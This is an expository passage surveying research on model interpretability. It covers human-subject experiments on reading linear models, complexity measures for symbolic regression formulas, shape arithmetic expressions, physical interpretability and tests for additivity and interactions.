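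The other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-covariate model predicted $1,190,000. People who saw coefficients estimated its price less accurately than people who didn't, and the group without any model did best.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. Visible coefficients made no difference to how well people corrected the bad predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. People who had already looked at each apartment without the model might have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms before a display full of numbers could distract them. They also had their own first estimate in view when they gave their final one, whereas people in the earlier experiments had their guess at the model's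 prediction in view. When the model's price was far too high, an accurate guess at it could have pulled their own estimate up.

The fourth experiment distinguished between the two explanations. Its 800 participants did not guess the model's prediction, so an earlier guess could not raise their estimates. All of them had the two-covariate model, but only some could see its coefficients. Half also saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average if they saw the coefficients and at $1.32 million if they didn't. With the warning, both groups gave an average of $1.27 million. The pattern was similar for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

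The researchers call the likely cause information overload, by which they mean that the numbers on the screen divide a person's attention, not that there is too much to hold in memory. The result supports this explanation, because the harm remained when people made no guesses and disappeared when they were warned where to look. But a price may instead look better justified when the calculation behind it is visible, and a warning would weaken that impression too. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought.

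In either case, the experiment counts against the assumption that visible coefficients protect people from a model's mistakes. Participants who could see the reason for the bad price, in a formula with three fixed numbers, did worse than those who could not. However, the participants were members of the public working quickly for a small payment. A professional valuer might treat $350,000 per bathroom as an obvious warning sign.

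### How people take short cuts

These results show how often people got an answer right, but not how they arrived at it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, began by asking 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Each item had six covariates, such as the alcohol content of a wine or the height of a mushroom. The researchers called the categories Type 1 and Type 2 so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms.

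The students saw a simpler model that approximated the network, either a list of coefficients with a constant or a decision tree, instead of the network's own formula. With the coefficients, the sign of the total indicated one of two types. On some questions, the students had to answer from memory, without seeing the coefficients or the tree.

Some students with coefficients multiplied and added, but rounded heavily and left out terms that looked small. One ignored the acidity and sulphur dioxide of the wines because their contributions were only fractions, and another looked mainly at the height and width of the mushrooms and the constant. This worked as long as the total was well away from zero. When it was close, one student said, "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

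Other students looked at the sign of each coefficient and a bar on the screen that showed whether the value was high or low, and combined these without multiplying. For instance, a wine with high alcohol and little vinegar taint was probably Type 2. With decision trees, the students followed the branches from one question to the next. Doing this from memory was harder because they had to recall both the covariate and the number to compare it with at every step.

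With all these methods, people do less than the formula requires, much like the chunking and segmentation that Halford and colleagues described. The methods are sensible for a yes-or-no answer, because a small term changes the answer only when the others nearly cancel out. They would be less useful for predicting a price, because leaving out any term makes the prediction wrong by the size of that term.

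The main experiment recruited 340 participants online, who each answered 40 questions about the network's predictions and 40 about how to change them. The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, slightly more than the 27,200 expected from these numbers. One group used coefficients, another used trees, and a third used a mixture. Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and did not take part, so the results apply to people who could already read the display.

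With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. From memory, they were correct 63.9% of the time for both. Someone who used a tree or a set of coefficients perfectly would have scored about 90%, because that is how often the simpler models agreed with the network. Guessing would have scored 50%.

People given coefficients did about as well from memory as with the coefficients in front of them. For wines, they scored 72.3% from memory, while people recalling a tree scored 63.9%. For mushrooms, they scored 65.6% even with the coefficients visible, compared with 78.7% for people who could see a tree. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data contained more relationships that a straight-line term can't represent, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

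They also conclude that coefficients are easier to memorise than rules. But their interviews suggest that participants may have used only the signs and the bars, in which case removing the coefficients took away little that they had been using. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could have picked up which covariates mattered without remembering any numbers.

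The researchers compared models that used three covariates with models that used all six, and shallower trees with deeper ones, and found no significant difference in accuracy in either comparison. This seems to contradict the apartment experiments, in which people predicted a visible model's output much less accurately when it had eight covariates than when it had two. The difference in the tasks may explain this. People who attend only to the largest contributions can get most yes-or-no answers right whether a model has three terms or six, but ignoring the smaller terms makes a price estimate less accurate. Participants in the newer study also had 40 questions with feedback to help them learn what they could ignore.

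Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer simulation of human reasoning and fit it to each participant's answers. In the simulation, judging by bars and signs was more accurate for wines (73% against 48% for rough calculation), while rough calculation was more accurate for mushrooms (63% against 53%). The researchers attribute the difference to the larger values in the wine data, which make sums harder to do mentally. These percentages come from the simulation, so they are only indirect evidence of how well each method works for people.

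In the other half of the experiment, participants had to change one covariate so that the network's answer switched to the other type. For wines, people with coefficients succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with trees 26.8%. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. One student in the interviews had used the coefficients correctly. The total was 290 and the coefficient for height was 90. Dividing the first by the second gives a little over 3, so lowering the height by 4 would make the total negative. Others picked the covariate with the largest coefficient and moved it until they thought the answer would change, or repeated a change from an earlier question.

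A participant could calculate the right change for the visible formula and still fail, because a change counted as a success only if it switched the network's own answer. The network doesn't always switch at the point the coefficients suggest, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that people did the division badly.

### Predicting a model without understanding its terms

A correct prediction doesn't prove that someone used the formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 ranking algorithms, without telling them how the algorithm worked. Participants then predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher.

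People made good predictions when the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would themselves. This held even for algorithms built on large language models, whose formulas nobody could run by hand. When an algorithm failed any of these conditions, predictions were close to chance, even for some algorithms that did little more than count words. In this experiment, how easily people could predict an algorithm depended on whether they recognised the idea behind its ranking, which a short formula did not guarantee.

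People can also predict correctly by using a superficial cue. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify artificial graphs of values over time, using explanations that highlighted part of each graph. The paper acknowledges that someone could succeed by associating the highlighted shape with a category, without grasping the rule behind the classification. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its full title of a similar problem when language models replace human participants, because the models "can bypass explanations".

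A person can also understand a term without being able to predict the output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their absurd apartments by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms. They could see, without calculating a price, that the model would put an unreasonably high value on an additional bathroom if nothing else changed. Their participants saw the same coefficient and had to calculate prices with it, but the experiment mostly measured how close those prices came to the model's.

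Some participants may have learned what the coefficients meant. In a small trial before the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-covariate model soon gave estimates closer to the predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments and applied them to new ones. They could also have learned the general level of the model's prices, although people in the other groups had the same opportunity and did so less.

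The "what if" questions come closest to testing whether people can read one term. In the logistic regression, a participant needed only the coefficient of the input that had changed, the size of the change and the old total. But 62% correct is hard to interpret, because participants could have understood the coefficient and made a mistake in the addition, or guessed the right answer without understanding it. Scores on the task of switching the network's answer are hard to interpret for the same reasons, and the mismatch between the network and the visible coefficients makes them even harder to interpret.

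A more direct test would ask people how much the predicted price rises with one more bathroom, instead of asking for the price itself. For the formula in the apartment experiments, the answer is $350,000 for every apartment. If the formula also contained a term for area × bathrooms, participants would need to ask for the floor area before answering, and those who gave a single figure would show that they had taken the bathroom coefficient to be the whole effect.

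## What makes a formula hard to read: length, nesting and kinds of operation

Most of the models in these experiments used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons. Scientific formulas often contain sines, logarithms and square roots too, and scientists now search for such formulas in their data using symbolic regression. In this method, a computer looks for a short formula that fits the data, choosing both its form and the numbers in it. A common version starts with many random formulas, then repeatedly keeps the ones that fit well and recombines their parts. Longer formulas can usually fit the data more closely, so the program also needs a measure of how complicated each formula is. If that measure doesn't match what people find hard, the search may favour formulas that are rated as simple but that people struggle to read.

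### Counting symbols

The usual measure of a formula's complexity is its number of symbols, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*. They object that this count ignores how the symbols fit together, so search programs find short, accurate formulas that make no physical sense and are ill-conditioned, meaning a tiny error in one number can greatly change the result. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a collection of 664 test problems for symbolic regression, sorts its formulas into simple, moderate and complex by counting operations alone, so a sine or an exponential adds no more than a plus sign.

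The same function can also be written as formulas of different lengths. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example x⁴ + x³, which takes five operations if squaring is the only power available. The equivalent formula x² × (x² + x) takes four, or three if the reader works out x² once and uses it twice.

The house-price formula with an interaction between area and bathrooms has 15 symbols. The version below has 11 and always gives the same price:

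predicted price = 0.5 × (area + 60) × (bathrooms + 4) − 20

This version makes it easy to see that an extra bathroom adds half of (area + 60). But the 60 and the 4 don't correspond to anything in a house, so a buyer would have trouble explaining either bracket.

A longer formula can be easier to reason about than a shorter one, as de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues point out in *SRBench++*, a benchmark based on a competition between symbolic regression programs. They compare f(g(h(x))), which has four symbols, with f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight. In the longer formula, a reader can look up f, g and h separately at the same x. In the nested one, the reader has to know h(x) before knowing which part of g matters, and then g(h(x)) before knowing which part of f matters.

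Some programs give each operation a weight to account for this. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes a measure that multiplies an operation's weight by the total complexity of everything it acts on. If x has a complexity of 1 and sine has a weight of 3, sin x scores 3 and sin(sin(sin x)) scores 27. Three separate sines joined by plus signs score 9 if addition has a weight of 1.

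This rule can also penalise a plain sum, because many programs store a + b + c + d as ((a + b) + c) + d. With a weight of 2 for addition, the nested form scores 22, but the sum scores 8 if a single addition can take all four variables. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Aldeia reports that researchers have not agreed on a measure of interpretability.

Another measure he describes adds the information needed to write down a formula to the information needed to correct its errors. It would count the thousands of digits in the constant in Boué's formula, whereas a count of symbols treats that constant as one symbol.

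### A score based on people's answers

Virgolin and colleagues estimated the weights from people's answers to an online quiz. They advertised it to research groups, on Reddit and on Twitter, and received 334 responses in about 35 days. Each person answered eight questions, which gave 2,672 answers. The questions came from a pool based on 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

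Half of the questions tested simulatability. One of them asked which of four numbers was closest to (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. Other questions asked people to pick the correct graph of a formula.

The other half tested decomposability, meaning whether people could tell what a formula does as one variable moves through a range and the others stay fixed. For example, people had to say whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is always defined between x = −1 and x = 1, and whether it stays within bounds. It is undefined when x is positive, because the sine is then negative, but where it is defined, it stays within bounds. People also rated their confidence in every answer.

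The researchers grouped formulas that had the same size and the same numbers of three kinds of feature. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, so a formula that everyone answered correctly and with full confidence would get 100%. They then fitted a linear model to these results:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings

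Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. A direct nesting is a non-arithmetic operation applied straight to the result of another, as in sin(cos x).

A sum of eight terms of the form coefficient × variable has 31 symbols and 15 operations, all arithmetic, so its score is 79.1 − 6.2 − 7.5 = 65.4. The formula sin(cos(sin x)) has only four symbols, but it has three operations, all non-arithmetic, and two direct nestings, so its score is 79.1 − 0.8 − 1.5 − 10.2 − 9 = 57.6. The sum would need 13 terms to score lower than the nested formula. Adding another coefficient × variable term lowers the score by 1.8 points, while wrapping one more sine around sin(cos(sin x)) lowers it by 8.6.

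These numbers are rough. After the researchers dropped every group with fewer than ten answers, 73 groups remained to fit. When they predicted each group from the others, the model explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.545, where 1 is a perfect fit). The average error was 26%, so an eight-point difference between two formulas is weak evidence about that particular pair.

The score also counts calculating an output and describing a formula's behaviour as equally good tests of understanding. It combines correctness with confidence, so a group with half of the answers right and full confidence gets the same score as a group with all of the answers right and half the confidence. No formula in the quiz had more than four variables, so even the sum of eight terms goes beyond the data. A sum of 45 terms would get a negative score, which is impossible for a percentage.

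The score doesn't account for interactions between variables. The five-term price formula with floor area, bathrooms and age scores 69.0, better than the sum of eight separate terms, although a reader of the price formula has to relate four variables at once. The quiz could hardly have revealed this problem, because the questions about one variable held the others fixed, so nobody had to work out how the effect of one variable changes with another.

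Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of length in a symbolic regression program and ran it on 13 datasets. The formulas it found were often slightly longer than those found by minimising length, but had fewer non-arithmetic operations and fewer nestings. From looking at examples, the researchers judged the new formulas at least as easy to interpret, though a quiz about them would have been a better test.

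### Ten seconds to read a formula

An earlier experiment found almost the reverse. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed formulas to 20 people who had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Participants saw each formula for ten seconds, then wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). After five practice formulas, they saw 25 more in random order.

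Length alone predicted the ratings well, with an R² of 0.79 for the number of symbols and 0.80 for the number of operations. Every formula with up to seven symbols got a typical rating of 0.3 or lower. But formulas of equal length sometimes got quite different ratings, so Icke and Rosenberg also looked at nesting and at blocks, the distinguishable pieces of a formula. For the same length, deeper nesting made a formula seem harder, and having more blocks made it seem easier, probably because each block can serve as a chunk.

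The table compares their results for four formulas with the scores the model from the online quiz would give. Higher ratings and lower scores both mean a harder formula.

| Formula | Symbols | Typical rating | Written correctly, out of 20 | Score from the quiz model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^√(log(t²)) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 | 49 to 57 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.375 | 12 | 60 |
| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.625 | 2 | 74 |
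| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 0.75 | 1 | 71 |

The first score depends on whether squaring counts as arithmetic. The quiz also had no logarithms or exponentials, so its model is only a rough guide here. Even so, the two formulas people found hardest are the two that the model scores as easiest.

Differences between the tasks explain most of the disagreement. Icke and Rosenberg tested memory, and a weighted sum with five arbitrary numbers is hard to remember because a person has to match each number with a letter. The formula e^√(log(t²)) is easy to remember, even for someone with no idea what its graph looks like. In the second formula in the table, the two log x terms cancel, leaving log y − log t, but a participant could copy the formula perfectly without noticing this.

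People gave their ratings as part of the same task, so the effort of remembering probably affected what they called hard to understand. The researchers also wrote every division on one line with a slash to avoid a visual cue, which may have made fractions harder to read than they would be in a textbook. The ratings are useful for someone who has to remember a formula or take it in from a slide, but the quiz is closer to the situation of someone who has the formula on paper.

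### Tracing the effect of one input

Since the result depends so much on the task, one option is to choose the task first. In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) choose single-feature global perturbation analysis, which means working out how changing one input affects the output in general. Physicists and people who design risk scores often analyse formulas this way. On this approach, a formula's complexity is how hard that analysis is, regardless of how many symbols the formula has.

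This can disagree with length. In the sum of eight terms, increasing a variable by 1 changes the output by that variable's coefficient, whatever the values of the other seven terms. The reader needs one number and can ignore most of the 31 symbols. The formula x / (x + y) has only five symbols, but raising x from 1 to 2 adds about 0.17 to the result when y is 1 and about 0.08 when y is 10. Raising x from 2 to 3 adds different amounts. To describe the effect of x, a reader has to know the starting value of x and the value of y.

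Formulas with interactions can still be easy to analyse in this way if the reader describes changes as ratios. In Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance divides the force by four, whatever the masses are. The decrease in newtons does depend on the masses, so the same formula can seem simple or complicated depending on whether the reader asks about the ratio or the difference.

Which formulas are easier to read depends on the reader's task, so no single ranking from easy to hard fits every task. Working out the output of x / (x + y) takes one addition and one division, while the sum takes 15 operations. Someone checking a prediction will therefore prefer the fraction, but will prefer the sum when asking what would happen if one input changed.

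### Using each variable only once

A program can also build formulas by rules that are meant to keep them readable. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, start from the problem that some simple relationships have no simple formula. One example is the stress–strain curve of aluminium, which shows how strongly the metal resists as a machine stretches it. An engineer can read the stages of stretching from the graph. To fit such a curve closely, a symbolic regression program produced this:

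168 × cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x))) × (x − 2.03)) − 88.1

Their alternative, the shape arithmetic expression, is a formula that can refer to graphs. Each graph plots a shape function, a curve that takes one number and returns another. The computer fits the curve to the data, and the reader looks at the plot. An additive model only adds such curves together, while a shape arithmetic expression can also subtract, multiply and divide them, or use the result of a calculation as the input to another curve.

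Two rules determine which of these expressions count as transparent. First, a curve applied to a variable or to another transparent part is transparent. A reader who knows what values the inner part can take can look them up on the plot. Second, the sum, difference, product or quotient of two transparent parts is transparent only if the parts share no variables.

The second rule works because parts without shared variables can change independently. If one part ranges from 2 to 5 and another from 1 to 3, their sum ranges from 3 to 8 and their product from 2 to 15. This method can fail if the parts share a variable. For x between 0 and 1, both x and 1 − x range from 0 to 1, but their product never exceeds 0.25. The reader has to look at the expressions in both parts together to find that limit.

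Each step combines two parts into a result, so the reader relates at most three quantities at a time. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also forbid applying one curve directly to another, since a single curve could replace both, and they leave out separate constants because the curves can absorb them. Each variable therefore appears at most once, and a formula with n variables has at most 4n − 2 symbols, so a separate limit on length is unnecessary. With eight variables, the maximum is 30 symbols, compared with 23 for an additive model.

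They found that 86 of 100 equations in a standard collection from physics can take this form. One that seems at first to break the rules gives the frequency ω of light from a moving source:

ω = (1 + v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) × ω₀

Here v is the speed, c is the speed of light and ω₀ is the original frequency. The speed appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it is hard to see how changing it affects the frequency. But both parts depend only on v/c, so a single curve s can replace them, giving ω = s(v/c) × ω₀. The plot shows that s always rises, and rises very steeply as v/c approaches 1. At v/c = 0.6, s equals 2, so the frequency doubles. The curve stops flattening and begins to steepen at v/c = −0.5, not at 0 as the paper states. A plot is easy to read but less exact than a formula.

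The most impressive example concerns heating ice. The inputs are the mass m, the starting temperature t₀ (between −100 °C and 0 °C) and the energy E, and the model predicts the final temperature as

t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀))

This fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. An additive model reached 0.758, or 0.875 with terms for pairs of variables, and ordinary symbolic regression reached 0.867 with a formula of 40 symbols. The curve s₁ rises except for two flat stretches, one while the ice melts and one while the water boils. The width of the first gives 78.85 calories per gram for melting, close to the true value of 79.72, so a reader can learn some physics from one part of the model.

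The rules exclude some formulas that people may need. The factored price formula with area and bathrooms follows the rules, with (area + 60) and (bathrooms + 4) as the two curves and a third curve for the final multiplication and subtraction. But the five-term formula, in which the value of a bathroom also depends on the age of the house, can't be rewritten so that each variable appears only once.

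A transparent formula can also contain strong interactions. The turning force on a lever is its length multiplied by the applied force and by the sine of an angle. A reader can understand the sine curve alone, but the effect of lengthening the lever still depends on the applied force and the angle. The rules make it possible to understand what each part does to its own input, but not necessarily how much that part changes the prediction.

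Kacprzyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that some curves may be hard to interpret and that many layers of curves increase the mental load. Their experiments measure how well the formulas fit, so the claim that people can understand the formulas depends on the assumption that people understand a formula by breaking it into parts.

### Whether a short equation explains anything

Researchers who use computers to discover scientific equations often want to understand why a formula holds, as well as to predict how it behaves. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that the field has confused this understanding with sparsity, or having few terms. They classified 16 earlier works on equation discovery and symbolic regression and found that all of them connected interpretability with sparsity, but only two also required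 the terms to have a physical meaning.

Their first example is an elastic beam, fixed at one end, with a force pushing on the other. A program might find that

displacement = λ₁ × force − λ₂ × force²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs when a beam bends a lot. Now suppose the same formula relates exam results to hours of study. It is just as short, but no theory of learning says what the squared term represents. The engineer understood the terms because of what engineers already knew about beams.

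In another example, an equation describes how the concentration of a substance changes as the substance moves with a fluid, spreads out and reacts. The program finds a term for each of these processes, plus one that multiplies the concentration by the size of its gradient. This extra term is short, and the equation may predict new data well, but nobody knows what process the term represents.

Rowan and Doostan contrast this with a long formula for the energy stored in a deformed material. The formula has a logarithm containing three exponentials, each inside a bracket raised to a different power. They call the formula interpretable because stored energy has a definite role in the theory of materials, and they would say the same of a large neural network that replaced it.

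Rowan and Doostan define a model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model derived this way. Sparsity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but Rowan and Doostan say they became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. They accept that, under their definition, a newly discovered basic principle isn't interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from.

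The argument is right that a formula doesn't contain the meaning of its terms, but the definition covers only one kind of understanding. Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long. Someone could use and check this law before Newton was born. An engineer knows what the energy formula's output represents but can't tell by looking at the formula how the output will change with the inputs, as Rowan and Doostan say. The formula would fail Lipton's test of decomposability, because its inner coefficients and exponents have no intuitive explanation.

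They still think short equations are useful, because scientists are more likely to later find a derivation that explains an equation with a few ordinary terms than one that explains a neural network. They doubt that this benefit extends to empirical relations such as the energy formula, which nobody expects to derive.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues give an example in which the short formula does have the clearer meaning. A pendulum that gradually comes to rest follows

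e^(−x) × cos(6x)

and a sum of five cosines, with different coefficients and frequencies, fits its motion well too. In the product, e^(−x) is the fading and cos(6x) is the swing. The cosines in the sum don't correspond to five separate motions of the pendulum, and they have to cancel in the right places to reproduce the fading. Being able to split a formula into a sum is therefore no guarantee that its terms mean anything separately, and a product can have parts that do.

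### An expert's judgement

If the meaning of a formula depends on outside knowledge, a subject expert's judgement should be a better guide than a symbol count. De Franca and colleagues included an expert's judgement in their competition. The programs had to predict Covid-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead, using data from the previous two weeks. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert, then rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5 for the best model from each program.

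The winning program, uDSR, produced a fairly simple and plausible linear model with one interaction, and its predictions were good. But the final ranking combined the expert's rating with accuracy and length, so winning doesn't show that she found the formula the easiest to understand. Her ratings also weren't independent of accuracy and length, because she saw the accuracy, a simplicity score based on length, and graphs of the predictions next to the formula.

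The researchers acknowledge that the job was difficult even for an expert. She first had to decide what would make a model interpretable, and she rated the models one at a time because comparing every pair would have taken too long. When new programs appear, other researchers can count symbols again but can't easily repeat her judgement. With only one expert, it is also impossible to tell how much of a rating reflects her own preferences rather than the formula.

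Trust also differs from understanding. An expert might trust a formula she can't follow if its graph matches the data, or distrust one she fully understands if it leaves out vaccination. It would be more informative to ask experts what each term implies about the epidemic and whether they believe it, and to include some models with a deliberate mistake, as the apartment experiments did.

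## Why a linear model can be read one term at a time

An expert can judge what a single term implies only if the term's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the formula. Linear models meet this condition. A linear model with p covariates has the form

f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where the x's are the covariates, b₀ is the constant and the other b's are the coefficients. The original house-price model, with one term for area and one for bathrooms, is the case p = 2.

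### The argument

Suppose that one covariate, xⱼ, rises by one and the others stay the same. Every term except bⱼxⱼ has the same value before and after. Subtracting the old prediction from the new one therefore leaves

bⱼ(xⱼ + 1) − bⱼxⱼ = bⱼ

In a linear model, the effect of changing one covariate does not depend on the values of the others. If the coefficient on bathrooms is 30, an extra bathroom adds 30 to the predicted price of a studio flat or a mansion, and it would still add 30 if the formula had 200 other terms.

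A person can therefore describe the effect of a bathroom without knowing the floor area, the coefficient for area or how many other terms there are. Several people can also divide the terms among themselves. A roofer can judge whether the coefficient for the age of the roof is plausible, and a transport planner can judge the one for distance to the station, without either knowing the other's conclusion.

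To understand one term, a reader has to relate only two quantities, the change in the covariate and the change in the prediction, which is well within the limit Halford and colleagues proposed. Adding covariates gives the reader more terms to read, but each is as easy to understand as before.

This claim about readers is less certain than the algebra. It follows from Halford's theory, but none of the experiments with worksheets and apartments tested it directly.

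Anyone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere, as the philosopher Räz points out in *ML interpretability* (2024). Most other models lack this property. Someone who knows that a model with 40 covariates is linear can, for example, recover the formula from 41 predictions: one for a reference house and, for each covariate, one for a house that differs from the reference only in that covariate.

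### How to test other formulas

The same idea gives a test for formulas that aren't linear. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) defines interactions by the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the slope for one covariate changes as the other changes. In the price formula with the term 0.5 × area × bathrooms, the slope for bathrooms is 30 + 0.5 × area. This slope rises by 0.5 with every square metre, so the mixed second derivative is 0.5.

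A smooth function on a box is additive exactly when all its mixed second derivatives are zero. "Smooth" means that the second derivatives are continuous, and a box allows every combination of values within the covariates' ranges. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Khoo, Low and Bressan, 2023) states the condition for splitting a function into a sum of two parts with no covariates in common. Repeating the split gives one part for each covariate.

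In a sum of one-covariate functions, the slope for area comes only from the function of area, so changing the number of bathrooms can't affect it. Conversely, if no slope ever changes when a different covariate changes, the model must be such a sum. We can turn a reference house into any other house by changing one covariate at a time, and each step changes the prediction by an amount that depends only on the old and new values of that covariate. The prediction for the new house is therefore the prediction for the reference house plus a sum of one-covariate functions.

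The box guarantees that the formula covers every house along the way. Suppose a formula instead covers homes of all sizes up to ten years old, but only small flats and large houses after that. Beyond ten years, the predicted price could fall gradually with age for large houses and stay constant for flats. Among homes of nearly the same size, the effect of age would not vary with area, so the mixed derivative would be zero throughout. But the effect of age would still differ between flats and houses.

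Checking for interactions with mixed derivatives also requires a smooth function. The hidden unit from the earlier example, max(0, 0.5 × area − 12 × bathrooms − 4), consists of two flat surfaces that meet at a kink. Its mixed derivative is zero on both surfaces and doesn't exist at the kink, so a program that calculated derivatives at a few points would miss the interaction.

A test with four predictions avoids this problem. It uses two values of each covariate, which give four combinations at the corners of a rectangle, and compares the sums of the predictions at opposite corners. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) shows that, for two inputs, the function is not additive if the sums differ. For homes of 40 and 80 square metres with two and three bathrooms, the hidden unit's value is 12 for the larger home with two bathrooms and 0 for the other three combinations, so one diagonal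 adds up to 12 and the other to 0. Equal sums on one rectangle don't prove that a function is additive, because additivity requires equal sums on every rectangle.

*On the separability of multivariate functions* (Goda, 2013) gives a version that needs no derivatives and works for any number of covariates. It starts from a reference house and changes one covariate at a time to match a new house, returning to the reference house after each change. The function is additive exactly when the resulting changes in prediction always add up to the full difference in prediction between the two houses. In the price formula with the interaction, going from 40 square metres and one bathroom to 80 and two raises the prediction from 230 to 400. The larger area alone adds 100 and the second bathroom alone adds 50, so the remaining 20 of the 170 increase is due to the interaction.

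These tests have uses beyond explaining models. Goda wanted to know when a computer can find the best value of each variable separately. Khoo and colleagues describe a symbolic regression program by Udrescu and Tegmark that uses such a test to split one search for a formula into two easier ones. When the test is applied to a network fitted to data, the result is rarely exactly zero even if the true relationship is additive, so researchers have to decide how close to zero is close enough.

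### What interactions cost the reader

A linear model with 40 covariates has 40 slopes. Any of the 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of covariates could also interact, as could any of the 9,880 groups of three. There are about 1.1 trillion groups of two to 40 covariates in total. *META-ANOVA* (2024) proposes a way to screen interactions so that a model can include only some of them.

Interactions also make the effect of each covariate harder to read. If all 780 pairs have a term of the form coefficient × xⱼ × xₖ, the effect of one more bathroom is the bathroom coefficient plus 39 products, one for each of the other covariates. The reader needs to know the values of those 39 covariates for a house to say what a bathroom adds to its predicted price. A model with ten covariates and all 45 of their pairs has only 55 terms besides the constant, far fewer than a linear model with 200 covariates, but the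 effect of each covariate still depends on the other nine.

An average effect depends on the sample as well as the formula when the model has an interaction. In the formula with one interaction, an extra bathroom adds 30 + 0.5 × area, so the average effect is 50 in a sample of homes that average 40 square metres and 70 in a sample that averages 80. Friedman warns that averages like these mix the properties of the model with those of the data.

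Not every interaction affects every term, however. Friedman tested his method on an artificial function of eight variables:

4 sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂) + 7x₃² + 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2) + 5 sin(π(x₇ + 0.1)x₈)

The variable x₃ appears only in 7x₃², so a reader can study that term alone, even though the function as a whole is not additive. The other variables fall into two pairs and a group of three, and the reader can study each group separately. This is much easier than considering all eight variables together, though the group of three still involves four quantities, the three variables and their contribution to the output. Friedman's program recovered these groups from 10,000 noisy data points and explained 97% of the variation in the function.

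### Curves and neural additive models

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in the 1980s. In their simplest form, these models replace each straight-line term bⱼxⱼ with a function fⱼ(xⱼ), which a reader can plot as a curve. The effect of changing one covariate still doesn't depend on the values of the others.

The effect does depend on the covariate's starting value. If the curve for area flattens out, 20 extra square metres might add 40 to the predicted price of a small flat but only 15 to that of a large house. The reader now has to relate three quantities (the old area, the new area and the change in price) instead of two, but still doesn't need to know the number of bathrooms.

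The functions can even be neural networks. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each covariate its own network and added the outputs. One of their designs has hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 fixed numbers for a single covariate. Nobody could run such a network by hand or say what its weights mean. But each network has only one input, so a graph can show everything it does. To get a prediction, the reader looks up the height of each curve and adds the heights. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, also notes that the curves in an additive model can be complex without hiding what each variable contributes.

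Raising the whole area curve by 10 and lowering the whole bathroom curve by 10 would leave every prediction the same, so the heights of the curves need a convention. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add a single constant to the model. A height of 15 then means 15 more than that covariate's average contribution. The difference between two points on the same curve doesn't depend on the convention.

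Agarwal and colleagues compared these models with ordinary networks, which can include interactions, and with linear or logistic regression.

| Task | Straight-line terms | One network per covariate | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Financial fraud (higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
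| Credit scores (error, lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |

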